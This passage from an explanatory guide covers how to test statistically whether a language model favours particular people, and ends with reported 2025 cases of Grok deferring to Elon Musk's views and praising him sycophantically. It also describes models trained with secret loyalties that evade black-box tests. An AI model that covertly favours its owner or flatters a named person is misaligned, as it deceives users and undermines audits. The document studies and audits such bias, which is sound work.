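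1. Sort the p-values as before.
2. Give the person in place $k$ the threshold $0.05k/1000$.
3. Find the last place in the list where the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Flag that person and everyone above.

The table shows the five most extreme results from another invented search of 1,000 people, some of whom the model may favour. The p-values and thresholds are in units of 1 in 100,000, and nobody ranked below these five passes.

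| Place | Wins out of 100 | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 0.5 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 2 | 71 | 3.2 | 5.01 | 10 |
| 3 | 69 | 18.3 | 5.01 | 15 |
| 4 | 69 | 18.3 | 5.02 | 20 |
| 5 | 66 | 179 | 5.02 | 25 |

Bonferroni and Holm both flag the first two people. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure flags the first four. The third person misses the threshold for third place, but the fourth person meets the threshold for fourth place, so step 4 also flags everyone ranked above them.

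The false discovery rate is the share of false positives on the list, averaged over many such searches. A 5% rate doesn't give 95% confidence in each person listed, and those who barely made the list are the most likely to be there by luck. That is acceptable if the list is a set of leads to follow up, but Bonferroni or Holm is safer for an accusation that a model favours one named person. If the model favours nobody, the choice matters less, because anyone flagged is then a false positive and all three procedures flag somebody in at most 5% of searches.

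### People tested on the same prompts

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid however the results for different people are related. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence. A stricter version works for any dependence, but with 1,000 tests it divides every threshold by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/1000$, or about 7.5.

Dependence also makes the number of false positives vary widely from one search to another. Suppose the officer saves money by using one control for everybody. Each of the 1,000 people, and the control, then faces the same rival 100 times, and she compares each person's share of wins with the control's. If the control's share equals its true average, only about 6 of the 1,000 will differ significantly from it. If it comes out two standard errors too low, about 220 will, almost all of them with a higher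 share than the control. The number of false positives still averages 50 over many searches, but she will run only one, and she could wrongly conclude from it that the model favours a fifth of the directory.

Shared prompts have a milder effect of the same kind. A prompt about rockets might help all the engineers, so a run of engineers at the top of the list is weaker evidence than it seems. A shuffling test can allow for this. The officer tosses a coin for each prompt, and on heads she swaps the labels "person" and "control" for all 1,000 pairs. She then records the largest lead anyone has. After several thousand repeats, she sets her threshold at the lead that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. Swapping everyone's labels together preserves the correlations between people's results. She needs plenty of prompts, though, since ten prompts allow only 1,024 arrangements.

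A rank test is of little use for a search this size. Reaching a p-value of 0.00005 would take 19,999 controls, and the target would have to score higher than all of them. Crawford and Howell's test needs far fewer controls, but it assumes that their scores follow a bell curve, which is hardest to check at such extremes.

### Why the winner's lead shrinks

The top scorer's result tends to reflect luck as well as any real favour from the model. The winner's observed lead will therefore usually be larger than the true one, even if the model does favour some people.

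Suppose the true chances of winning vary around 50% with a standard deviation $\omega$ of 2 points, and the noise in each observed share, $SE$, is 5 points. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate for a person with an observed share $Y$ is

$$\hat\theta = 50 + \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + SE^2}\,(Y - 50) = 50 + \frac{4}{4+25} \times 16 \approx 52.2$$

for the person who won 66%. The lead of 16 points shrinks to about 2. The 95% range for the true chance runs from about 49% to 56%, and there is only about a 7% probability that the true lead is above 5 points. With 2,500 answers per person, the noise would fall to 1 point and the estimate would keep four fifths of the observed lead.

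The officer can estimate $\omega$ from the search itself by subtracting the noise from the observed variance, as she did for prompts. Here the observed variance is 29 squared points and the noise is 25, which leaves 4, so the estimate of $\omega$ is 2 points. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the data supply the distribution that the estimates shrink towards. The result is rough but usable with 1,000 people, and would be nearly useless with 20. With 1,000, the remaining variance could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.5, which would put the winner's true chance between about 51% and 53%.

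The bell curve is a poor assumption for a model with a hidden loyalty, which might treat 999 people alike and strongly favour one other. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being favoured, meaning that the model's true rate of choosing them is 66%, and that the rate for everyone else is 50%. A score of 66 out of 100 is about 183 times as probable for a favoured person as for anyone else, but favoured people are so rare that a winner with this score has only about a 16% chance of being one. The average estimate of the winner's true rate is then 52.5%, almost the same as before, but it now reflects a small chance of strong favour, whereas the bell curve implied a probable small lead. These two explanations can't easily be distinguished using the search data, but retesting the winner would distinguish them.

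### Employers that discriminate

Economists have used these methods to identify individual employers. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters reported on more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. They aimed to send four pairs of applications for each job, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other.

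Employers contacted the applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. After the researchers removed sampling noise, the standard deviation of the gap across companies was 1.9 points. They used John Storey's procedure, which is related to Benjamini and Hochberg's, to hold the false discovery rate to 5%. It identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and about 22 of those identifications should be correct.

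The gaps between men and women varied even more across companies than the racial gaps did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and some companies favoured men while others favoured women. But the same method identified only one company that discriminated against men and none against women. The researchers explain that a larger share of companies discriminates by race, so any one company is more likely to do so before its results are considered. If a model favoured only one person in 1,000, that favour would be even harder to detect with this method.

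Ranking is difficult too. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, graded 97 of the companies. They gave a wrong ordering of two companies four times the weight of a correct one, so their method ranked one company above another only when that order was at least 80% likely to be correct. This produced four grades, with about 5% of all pairs in the wrong order. The estimated rank correlation between the grades and the true order was only 0.32, although some companies had received up to 1,000 applications. In the officer's search, if true favour varies by 2 points and she has 100 answers per person, a full ranking would put about 38% of pairs in the wrong order.

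The calculation carries over easily. Kline and colleagues studied many decision-makers and one attribute, while the officer has one decision-maker and many people, but both cases have a noisy gap for each unit. Some of the conditions behind the calculation are harder to meet. Kline and colleagues assume that the estimates for different companies are independent, which is reasonable when each company's estimate comes from its own vacancies, but less so when 1,000 people share the same prompts. They also assigned names to applications at random, so a zero gap was the right benchmark for a fair employer. For real people, zero is the wrong benchmark unless the controls remove differences in record and fame, and even then some ordinary spread between names remains.

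The third condition concerns the group average that a person's estimate shrinks towards. Industry explained about half the variation between companies, and using it improved the grades. Party or fame could be used the same way for people. If people in the target's party win 54% of the time on average, and vary around that by 2 points, an observed 66% shrinks to about 55.7%, because the estimate moves towards 54 instead of 50. Only the 1.7 points above the party average are then evidence about the person.

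The researchers found the same group effect when they ranked the applicants' first names. Contact rates clustered around two values, and the method sorted the names into two grades that closely matched race. A search for the name with the highest contact rate would probably have found a White name.

### Thousands of political figures

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of data that such a search would need. In November and December 2024, the researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people chosen from a database built on Wikipedia. The first prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the person's name. In a new conversation, the same model then read its own description and judged what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The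 researchers repeated this in up to six languages for each model and converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1.

The researchers compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists dominated the list of people whom the American models described more favourably. Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders dominated the list of people whom the Chinese models described more favourably. Luck alone would not sort people by their politics this way, so the results about groups are strong. However, the comparison changed both the language and the model's origin, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

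When comparing 2024 models from the same country, the researchers averaged over everyone who shared an ideological label, such as support for equality, and said they did so to gain statistical power. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to people with progressive labels, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, quotes one of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter given how widely people use the models.

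There is much less evidence about any one person. The 307,307 responses equal 3,991 people times 77 combinations of model and language, so each model described each person once per language. If Grok's English description of a senator scored 0.75, these data can't show whether a second description would have scored 0.5. The model also judged its own text, so the score reflects both how warmly it wrote and how it judges warmth.

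In the study's preprint, which has the same title, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) say they used the Mann–Whitney test for individual people. This test compares the ranks of two sets of scores. They describe no correction for testing thousands of people. The comparison between China and the United States had at most four Chinese and six American models for each person. Ten scores can be split into groups of four and six in 210 ways, so an exact test can't give a p-value below 1/210, or about 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for the 3,978 people who remained after filtering would require a p-value of about 0.000013 or less, so no individual could have passed, however differently the two groups of models described them. With Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, at least 379 people would have had to reach the minimum p-value for any result to count as significant.

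Buyl and colleagues plotted the 20 largest differences in each direction, which are the estimates that selection is most likely to have exaggerated. They noted that different models use the rating scale differently and that the paper's significance values do not account for this, so they made only relative comparisons between people.

A difference between Chinese and American models would not show that a particular model favours someone over that person's peers. An American model could describe a Hong Kong activist more warmly than a Chinese model does, but describe most other activists just as warmly. The study can suggest whom to test, and its data are public, so anyone can look up whom a given model rated highest. But looking up the highest-rated person is still a search through almost 4,000 people, however quick it is.

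### Comparisons nobody counted

A search is often larger than it looks. If the officer tests her 1,000 people on five tasks with four models, and treats each result separately, she has run 20,000 tests. If no model favours anyone, about 1,000 of the results will still be significant at the 5% level, about 500 of those in the person's favour. The Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.0000025, so a person needs 74 wins out of 100 to pass. The highest win rate by chance alone will be about 70%, which is roughly what the officer would have needed to pass in the smaller search. The true figure is probably a little lower, because one person's results on different tasks are related.

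Even with a single person, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result, and a 40% chance of producing at least one in that person's favour. Someone who reads only that "model C favours her for research grants" cannot tell that there were 19 other tests.

Trying several scoring methods, control groups or rules for excluding prompts adds to the number of tests in the same way. So does checking the results as they come in. If the model treats a person exactly like the control, an investigator who tests after every tenth of the data and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05 will still find "favour" or "disfavour" in nearly one in five studies.

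Anecdotes are the hardest case, because many people do the searching and nobody coordinates them. Suppose 10,000 users each pick someone they care about and have a model choose ten times between that person and an equal rival. If each choice is a coin flip, about ten users will see their person win every time. Those ten may well post screenshots, while the rest have no such result to post. An investigator who takes up one of these cases starts with a single name and may sincerely believe that no search took place. Because the number of comparisons is unknown, the investigator can't calculate a Bonferroni correction.

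The user may still have noticed a real preference, and the anecdote is a good reason to run a test, as long as the original answers don't count towards the result.

### Naming the person first

An investigator can avoid this problem by choosing the person before collecting the data used for the test. They do this by publishing a dated plan, usually called a preregistration, that names the person, the outcome, the controls, the prompts, the number of answers and the statistical test, including whether it checks only for favour or for a difference in either direction. Kline and colleagues registered such a plan for their experiment on employers. The plan should also state how refusals will be handled and when data collection will stop.

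The investigator then gathers new answers to new prompts. She is now running only one test, so the threshold returns to 0.05 and she needs 194 answers instead of 596 for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. If the top scorer in the original search was only lucky, that person should win about 50 of 100 new comparisons, and the chance of winning 60 or more is under 3%.

She can't pool the old and new data. The 66 lucky wins in the old data and the 50 in the new make 116 out of 200, which has a p-value of about 0.03. The old data would make the result significant even though the new data show no sign of a preference.

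Using new prompts in a retest matters as much as collecting new answers. Suppose the original search used ten prompts and the model favours nobody on average. With the 15-point variation between prompts assumed earlier, the luckiest of 1,000 people would lead by about 15 points even with unlimited answers, because those ten prompts happened to suit them. Reusing those prompts would reproduce the lead.

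A search and a confirmation can work together when the officer has no suspect at the start:

1. She tests all 1,000 people with 100 answers each and keeps the 50 with the most wins.
2. She publishes their names and the plan for the second round.
3. She tests each of the 50 with 1,000 answers to new prompts, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/50. A person now needs to win only about 55% of the time to pass.

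Somebody with a true rate of 60% has about a two in three chance of making the list and is then almost certain to pass the second round. The two rounds take 150,000 answers in total, while a single round with the Bonferroni correction would need 596,000 for an 80% chance of finding the same person. If the officer can't collect new data later, she can split her prompts at random beforehand, search with one half and leave the other untouched until she has named her candidates.

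Preregistration is easy to abuse by registering 20 plans for 20 people and publishing only the successful one. This is still a search through 20 people, so every registered test needs a published result. The second round should also use the same model version as the first, because a lead that disappears in a newer version may have been real in the older one.

Fresh data protect only against luck. A lead that comes from fame or list order will reappear in the second round.

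## What a finding of no favour can show

A retest that finds no significant lead for anyone doesn't show that the model treats people equally, because a test with too few answers would probably find no lead even if the model favoured someone. A high p-value can't show equal treatment either, because its calculation assumes there is no difference. Even so, around half of scientific papers report non-significant results as showing no effect, according to *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025).

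### A small gap between two names

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four small or older models score applicants from 0 to 10. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The 30 scenarios included graduate admissions, research jobs and business loans. The researchers kept the applicants' credentials the same and varied the name (three options) and the university (four), producing 1,440 scores.

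"Omar Al-Hassan" averaged 0.094 points more than "John Smith", with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.204. The researchers conclude that training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name, because the interval includes zero. But it also includes 0.2, so if 0.1 points is the smallest difference that matters, the data are compatible with both no difference and a difference twice that size.

The same paper treats a 0.126-point advantage for universities in richer countries as real because that interval excludes zero, although the two estimates are only 0.03 points apart. All four models scored Al-Hassan above Smith, by 0.05 to 0.125 points. If the name made no difference, four independent models would all favour the same name one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a preference, but it gives little reason to think the gap has disappeared.

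The comparison is meant to be between groups of names, but it uses only one invented name for each group, so it can't separate an effect of Arabic names from an effect of this particular name. It also doesn't show how the models treat any real person.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims there is no meaningful difference. The method comes from drug research. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) applies it to audits of pricing models, where a model passes only if the data show that the gap between groups is within the regulator's tolerance.

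1. Before collecting data, fix a margin $\delta$, which is the smallest effect of interest.
2. Measure the difference $d$ between the target and the controls, and its standard error.
3. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of $-\delta$ or lower, and separately whether they rule out $+\delta$ or higher:

$$z_L = \frac{d + \delta}{SE}, \qquad z_U = \frac{d - \delta}{SE}.$$

4. Conclude that any difference is smaller than the margin only if $z_L$ is above 1.645 and $z_U$ is below −1.645.

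Step 4 is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval, $d \pm 1.645\,SE$, to lie between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test cuts off 5% at its own end. The true difference can't be too high and too low at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

Suppose the foundation is about to adopt a new version of its model, and the board keeps its margin of 5 percentage points. On the grant prompt, the new version chooses Marsh in 52% of answers and a control in 50%. The conclusion depends on how many answers the officer collected.

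| Answers per name | Ordinary p-value | 90% interval for the difference | Verdict with a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.62 | −4.7 to +8.7 | Inconclusive |
| 3,000 | 0.12 | −0.1 to +4.1 | Passes |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | +0.8 to +3.2 | Passes, with a small preference for Marsh |

With 300 answers, $z_L$ is 1.7 but $z_U$ is only −0.7, so the officer can't rule out a lead of more than 5 points. With 3,000 answers, $z_U$ is −2.3 and the test passes. Neither result is significant in an ordinary test, so the ordinary p-value can't distinguish them. In the last row, the model does favour Marsh on this prompt, but by less than the board cares about.

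An officer who worries only about favour, and not about unfair treatment of Marsh, can drop the lower test, but with 300 answers she would still fail the upper test.

For a margin of 5 points and shares near one half, the number of answers per name that gives an 80% chance of passing is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}713,$$

if there is truly no difference. If the model really prefers Marsh by 2 points, she needs about 3,400, because the test then has to tell 2 points from 5.

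These numbers are for a single prompt. With the 15-point variation between prompts assumed earlier, ten prompts give a 90% interval of nearly 9 points either way no matter how many answers the officer collects, so a ten-prompt study can't pass. With 50 answers per name on each prompt, she would need about 110 prompts for an 80% chance of passing.

A finding of no favour depends on the margin, so the margin has to be chosen before the results are seen. The 90% interval for Al-Hassan's lead over Smith, worked out from the published 95% interval, is about 0.00 to 0.19. It fails with a margin of 0.1 and passes with a margin of 0.2, and anyone choosing between those margins now would already know the outcome of each choice. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and found no numerical margin stated in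 advance for any of them.

A margin also needs the right justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies a margin of 5 points by comparing it with gaps of 30 to 48 points between better and worse models. Five points is small by comparison, but a gap of that size can still mean that somebody misses out on a grant.

Halsey also describes the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two specific values explain the data. With 300 answers per name, the officer's result is only 1.2 times as probable if there is no difference as if Marsh truly leads by 5 points. With 3,000 answers per name, the ratio is 4.5. Halsey cites a suggestion that a ratio of 8 counts as moderately strong evidence, so even the design that passed falls short of that level.

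### Differences that cancel

An average near zero can come from large differences in opposite directions. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Similarly, a model could favour Marsh by 20 points on half the officer's tasks and disfavour her by 20 on the rest. With enough prompts, it would pass an equivalence test on the average. To claim that the model doesn't favour Marsh on any of the tasks, the officer needs each task to pass separately. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single failure is enough to defeat the claim. However, if each of 20 tasks has an independent 80% chance of passing, all 20 will pass only about 1% of the time.

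### When the behaviour never appears

Some kinds of favour either happen in an answer or don't. For example, a model might praise Marsh in reply to a question that has nothing to do with her. If the officer checks 300 independent answers and finds no such case, the true rate could still be above zero. When the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

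$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 answers the bound is about 1%, so a chatbot that answers a million such questions could still praise Marsh unprompted in about 10,000 of them. If the officer finds one case in 300 instead of none, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

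The rule doesn't apply to a choice between two applicants, since choosing Marsh once isn't an instance of favour. It also requires independent trials. If the 300 answers are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and answers to the same prompt always agree, the officer has only 30 independent observations and the bound is 9.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a rough correction for cases where the answers are less strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same prompt, the 300 answers count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.9%.

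The officer also has to recognise the behaviour when it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. If the officer's scorer catches only half the cases of unprompted praise, her bound doubles to 2%.

### Contexts that the test missed

A rate of 1% could mean that the model favours Marsh in 1% of answers to any prompt, or in every answer to 1% of prompts. Researchers treat these as separate problems, as the survey of earlier work in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) shows. Repeating one prompt 300 times would probably reveal the first kind of favour but would miss the second 99% of the time.

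To find favour that appears only in certain contexts, the officer needs many different prompts. If it appears in 1% of contexts, the chance that 100 randomly drawn prompts miss all of them is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

She needs 299 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

The officer can draw such a prompt and still miss the favour by looking only at the average. If the model always chooses Marsh over an equal rival in 1% of contexts and has no preference elsewhere, her average lead is half a percentage point, well inside the board's margin. The officer should therefore also retest the prompts with the largest leads, using fresh answers.

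In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The same approach might work for favour, though it would still extrapolate from the kind of query in the test.

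A larger sample does not help if the prompts come from the wrong population. A model might treat Marsh like anyone else in grant decisions but defend her whenever a journalist asks about a scandal. Testing it on ten thousand grant applications would not reveal this. Kaur shows that finding no cases in one population of prompts puts no upper limit on the rate in another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of safety-test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real ones.

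The officer can list the kinds of request that matter and sample from each, but this leaves her with fewer answers for each kind. If she divides 300 independent trials equally among ten kinds of request and finds no cases, the bound for each kind is 9.5%, not 1%.

### Apps, system prompts, languages and tools

A finding of no favour through a model's programming interface (API) may not hold for the app that most people use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the app between March and May 2026. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse through the app.

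For the five systems whose system prompts were in public circulation, adding those prompts to the API requests reduced the average absolute difference between the app and the API only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran the same version of each model. They measured benchmark scores, not the treatment of named people, but GPT-4o's preference for itself also differed between its website and the API. It is safest to test the product people use, with its own system prompt.

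Each language also needs its own test, because the effect of a name can change with the language, as it did for one of the AI code reviewers. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a hidden watermark for AI-written text, found no significant preference between marked and unmarked text in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi or Japanese, and then ran an equivalence test for each language with a margin of 5 points. An investigator could test for favour in the same way.

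Tools such as web search can give a model new information about a person while it is answering. Wang and colleagues switched tools off for ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to search, which made their comparison cleaner but left the effect of tools untested. A test with search switched off can't rule out favour that comes from the pages a model finds or the sources it tends to use. Likewise, a test with memory switched off can't rule out favour that comes from earlier conversations.

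A negative result also goes out of date, because companies make many updates silently, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns.

According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, models can already be trained to serve a particular person's interests in ways that black-box tests, which examine only a model's responses, do not detect.

### What the officer may write

None of these tests can support the statement "The model does not favour Helen Marsh." If the result is inconclusive, as with 300 answers per name, the officer should write, "We found no significant difference on this prompt, but we could not rule out a lead for Marsh of up to 8.7 percentage points."

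Suppose she has instead run 120 prompts with Marsh's name and 20 control names, and the result has passed. There is no standard form of words, but she could write:

> "Between 1 and 7 October 2026, we tested this version of the model through its API, in English, with the foundation's system prompt and without web search. On 120 prompts asking it to compare applicants, it chose Marsh 1 percentage point more often than the average control (90% interval −1.5 to +3.5). This is within the 5-point margin the board set beforehand. In 300 other requests, drawn independently from the foundation's records, it never praised her unprompted, so we are 95% confident that the rate for such requests is below about 1%. We did not test the app, other languages, web search or questions from the public."

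## The reported case of Grok and Elon Musk

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also answers questions publicly on X, the social network that Musk owns. On three occasions in 2025, people accused Grok of favouring him. They cited a line in its instructions the first time, a log of its searches the second, and many screenshots the third.

Morris (2025), in *Is Elon Musk a good person?*, reported that when users asked Grok that question in January 2025, it answered no, citing misinformation and labour practices at Musk's companies.

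### February 2025: an instruction about two named men

In February, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which xAI lets the public read, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out.

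Somebody at xAI wrote an instruction to shield two people, by name, from one type of criticism, so that person deliberately gave them special treatment. A model's answers alone can't show this intent. Babuschkin's account of who wrote the instruction and why comes only from the company. The instruction doesn't show how much Grok's answers changed.

Some answers from the same weekend were hostile to Musk. On Sunday 23 February a commentator on AI asked Grok who the biggest disinformation spreader on X was, and it replied "Elon Musk". TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* reports the same answer that day. On Monday the same question produced six paragraphs that discussed Musk, Trump and others but named no single worst offender. When TheWrap asked about the change, Grok replied that it had "recalibrated". Grok generated that explanation as it generates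 any other answer, so it does not establish that the system changed. xAI may have changed something overnight, but an unchanged model that names Musk two times out of three would also give two answers naming him and then one that doesn't about 15% of the time.

Earlier that month, users posted screenshots in which Grok said both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a terrible failure, and xAI patched it. These screenshots are as selective as the flattering ones that came later, so they don't show that Grok was biased against Musk, but they make it hard to argue that Grok consistently favoured him in February 2025.

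### July 2025: searches for Musk's views

Within days of Grok 4's release in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok* (2025), Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, describes testing this on his own paid account with the prompt "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict ..." On his first attempt, the visible log showed a web search for Musk's stance and then a search of X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Grok then answered "Israel".

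This log avoids several of the problems with comparing answers. The prompt didn't mention Musk, so neither the order of names nor a leading description of him could have caused the search. Nobody had to score the tone of a reply, because the search query contains the name of his account. A ranking of people would also miss what the log shows, since a model can defer to a man's opinions without praising him.

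Willison's own run doesn't show how often Grok searched for Musk's views. He warned that the same prompt can give different results at different times. He knew of two other cases in which Grok searched for Musk's views, and one in which it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". These four runs weren't a random sample, because people tend to share the runs that surprise them. Even if they were, three out of four would give a 95% Wilson interval from 30% to 95%.

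The wording of the question may also have mattered. When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran five searches and gave a long answer with a comparison table. He reports only one run of that version, so his warning about chance applies to this difference too.

The log also does not show that Musk's posts changed the answer. Grok's searches had returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and it might have answered "Israel" without seeing Musk's posts. To find out, a researcher would have to run the question many times with his posts in the search results and many times without them.

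Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt. He guessed that the model reasoned from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If this explanation is right, Grok deferred to Musk because he heads the company that made it, and it might have deferred to another owner in the same way.

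A larger test, Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, doesn't establish whether Grok 4 favours Musk, because it scored answers by political leaning. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, had four models agree or disagree with 2,500 political statements, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing). Grok averaged 0.655 overall and 0.514 on topics related to Musk and his companies. Promptfoo concluded that Grok was harsher on those companies than any other model, but a lower score means a more right-wing answer, not a harsher one. For example, opposing a new regulation on Tesla would lower the score while helping Tesla. All four models that served as judges found the same drop, but they used the same scale, so their agreement doesn't support Promptfoo's conclusion.

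### November 2025: better than everyone

On 19 and 20 November, X users asked Grok to compare Musk with a series of famous people. Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* and *11 Things Grok Says Elon Musk Does Better Than Anyone* collected many of the replies. Grok ranked Musk above LeBron James for "holistic fitness", above Tom Cruise as a film star, above Jerry Seinfeld as a comedian and above Jesus Christ as a role model.

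Users chose which replies to post, so the screenshots can't tell us how often Grok answered this way.

Still, the range of tasks and the content of some replies make a few lucky draws or one odd wording a poor explanation. James is a professional athlete, and no ordinary meaning of "more fit" puts Musk above him. Grok's reply called James the better athlete but counted Musk's 80-to-100-hour working weeks as a form of fitness. In another reply, Grok chose Musk over a cave diver to rescue a junior football team from a flooded cave. Divers carried out such a rescue in Thailand in 2018, without using the escape pod that Musk had offered. Questions like these have a correct answer, so Grok's replies can't be defended on the grounds that Musk's record really is better.

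List order is also a poor explanation for the whole set. Musk's name came last in a question about which quarterback to draft in 1998, second in the question about James, and first in a crude comparison with the actor Willem Dafoe, and Grok chose him each time. Some questions listed no names. When a user asked for the single greatest person in modern history, Grok answered "Elon Musk". But Gizmodo's collections don't include the same question with the names in both orders.

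The pattern had at least one partial exception. When a user asked who would win a fight between Musk and Mike Tyson, Grok replied that Tyson at his peak would overwhelm Musk physically, but that Musk might still win by using gadgets or getting around the rules. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) describes this reply as leaning towards Musk, but another reader could reasonably count it as a win for Tyson, so the headline goes further than the evidence. A study would need to set a rule for scoring such answers before anyone read them.

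Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", which means wording a request so that a system produces something its maker tried to prevent. That fits some of the examples, since users were baiting Grok by then, and one got it to predict that Musk would be unbeatable at eating excrement. But The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* points out that many of the prompts were open-ended. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* says Musk didn't explain how such straightforward questions could be adversarial.

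His explanation could have been tested by replacing Musk's name in the prompts with Jeff Bezos's or Tim Cook's. If the wording alone caused the praise, Grok should have praised Bezos and Cook similarly.

404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* suggested that someone had reprogrammed Grok to treat Musk like a god. Engadget noted that the praise began within days of an update to Grok 4.1. The timing makes a link plausible, but a change in training or instructions can have unintended effects. When Engadget asked xAI about it, the company replied only "Legacy Media Lies".

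### The fall of Rome, according to Musk and Gates

One of the November examples was already a small name swap. Musk has argued that population decline brought down the Roman Empire. According to Gizmodo, an X user who disagreed with him posted screenshots in which Grok accepted the claim when it was attributed to Musk and rejected it when it was attributed to Bill Gates.

The two replies were more alike than that summary suggests, and they differed much more in their verdicts than in their history. Rude Vulture's *Elon Musk’s mention radically impacts Grok’s answers* quotes both. The reply about Gates began with "No" and described population decline as more a symptom and contributing factor than the main cause. The reply about Musk began with "Yes" and described it as a real and important factor, but only one piece of a larger puzzle. Both mentioned the Antonine Plague and archaeological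 evidence of abandoned countryside.

A single pair of replies shows only that Grok could produce both, and sampling noise could easily explain the difference. Repeating each prompt a few times could have settled whether noise was the explanation. If Grok had said "yes" for Musk five times out of five and "no" for Gates five times out of five, the two-sided p-value from shuffling the labels would have been 2/252, or 0.008.

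Repeating the questions wouldn't have shown whether Grok favoured Musk or disfavoured Gates, whom Musk often attacks. Telling these apart required attributing the claim to other people, such as a historian and several other executives, and to nobody. Each question also needed a fresh conversation, with the order varied, because in a shared conversation the first reply could have affected the second. The number of people involved is unclear, since Rude Vulture says two users asked the questions and Gizmodo names one.

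The two names also differ in that Musk has made the claim publicly, so a search could find his posts and arguments. If Gates has never made it, Grok's response may have been more sceptical because the claim was misattributed. A better test would use claims that neither man is known to have made.

### Two days of answers

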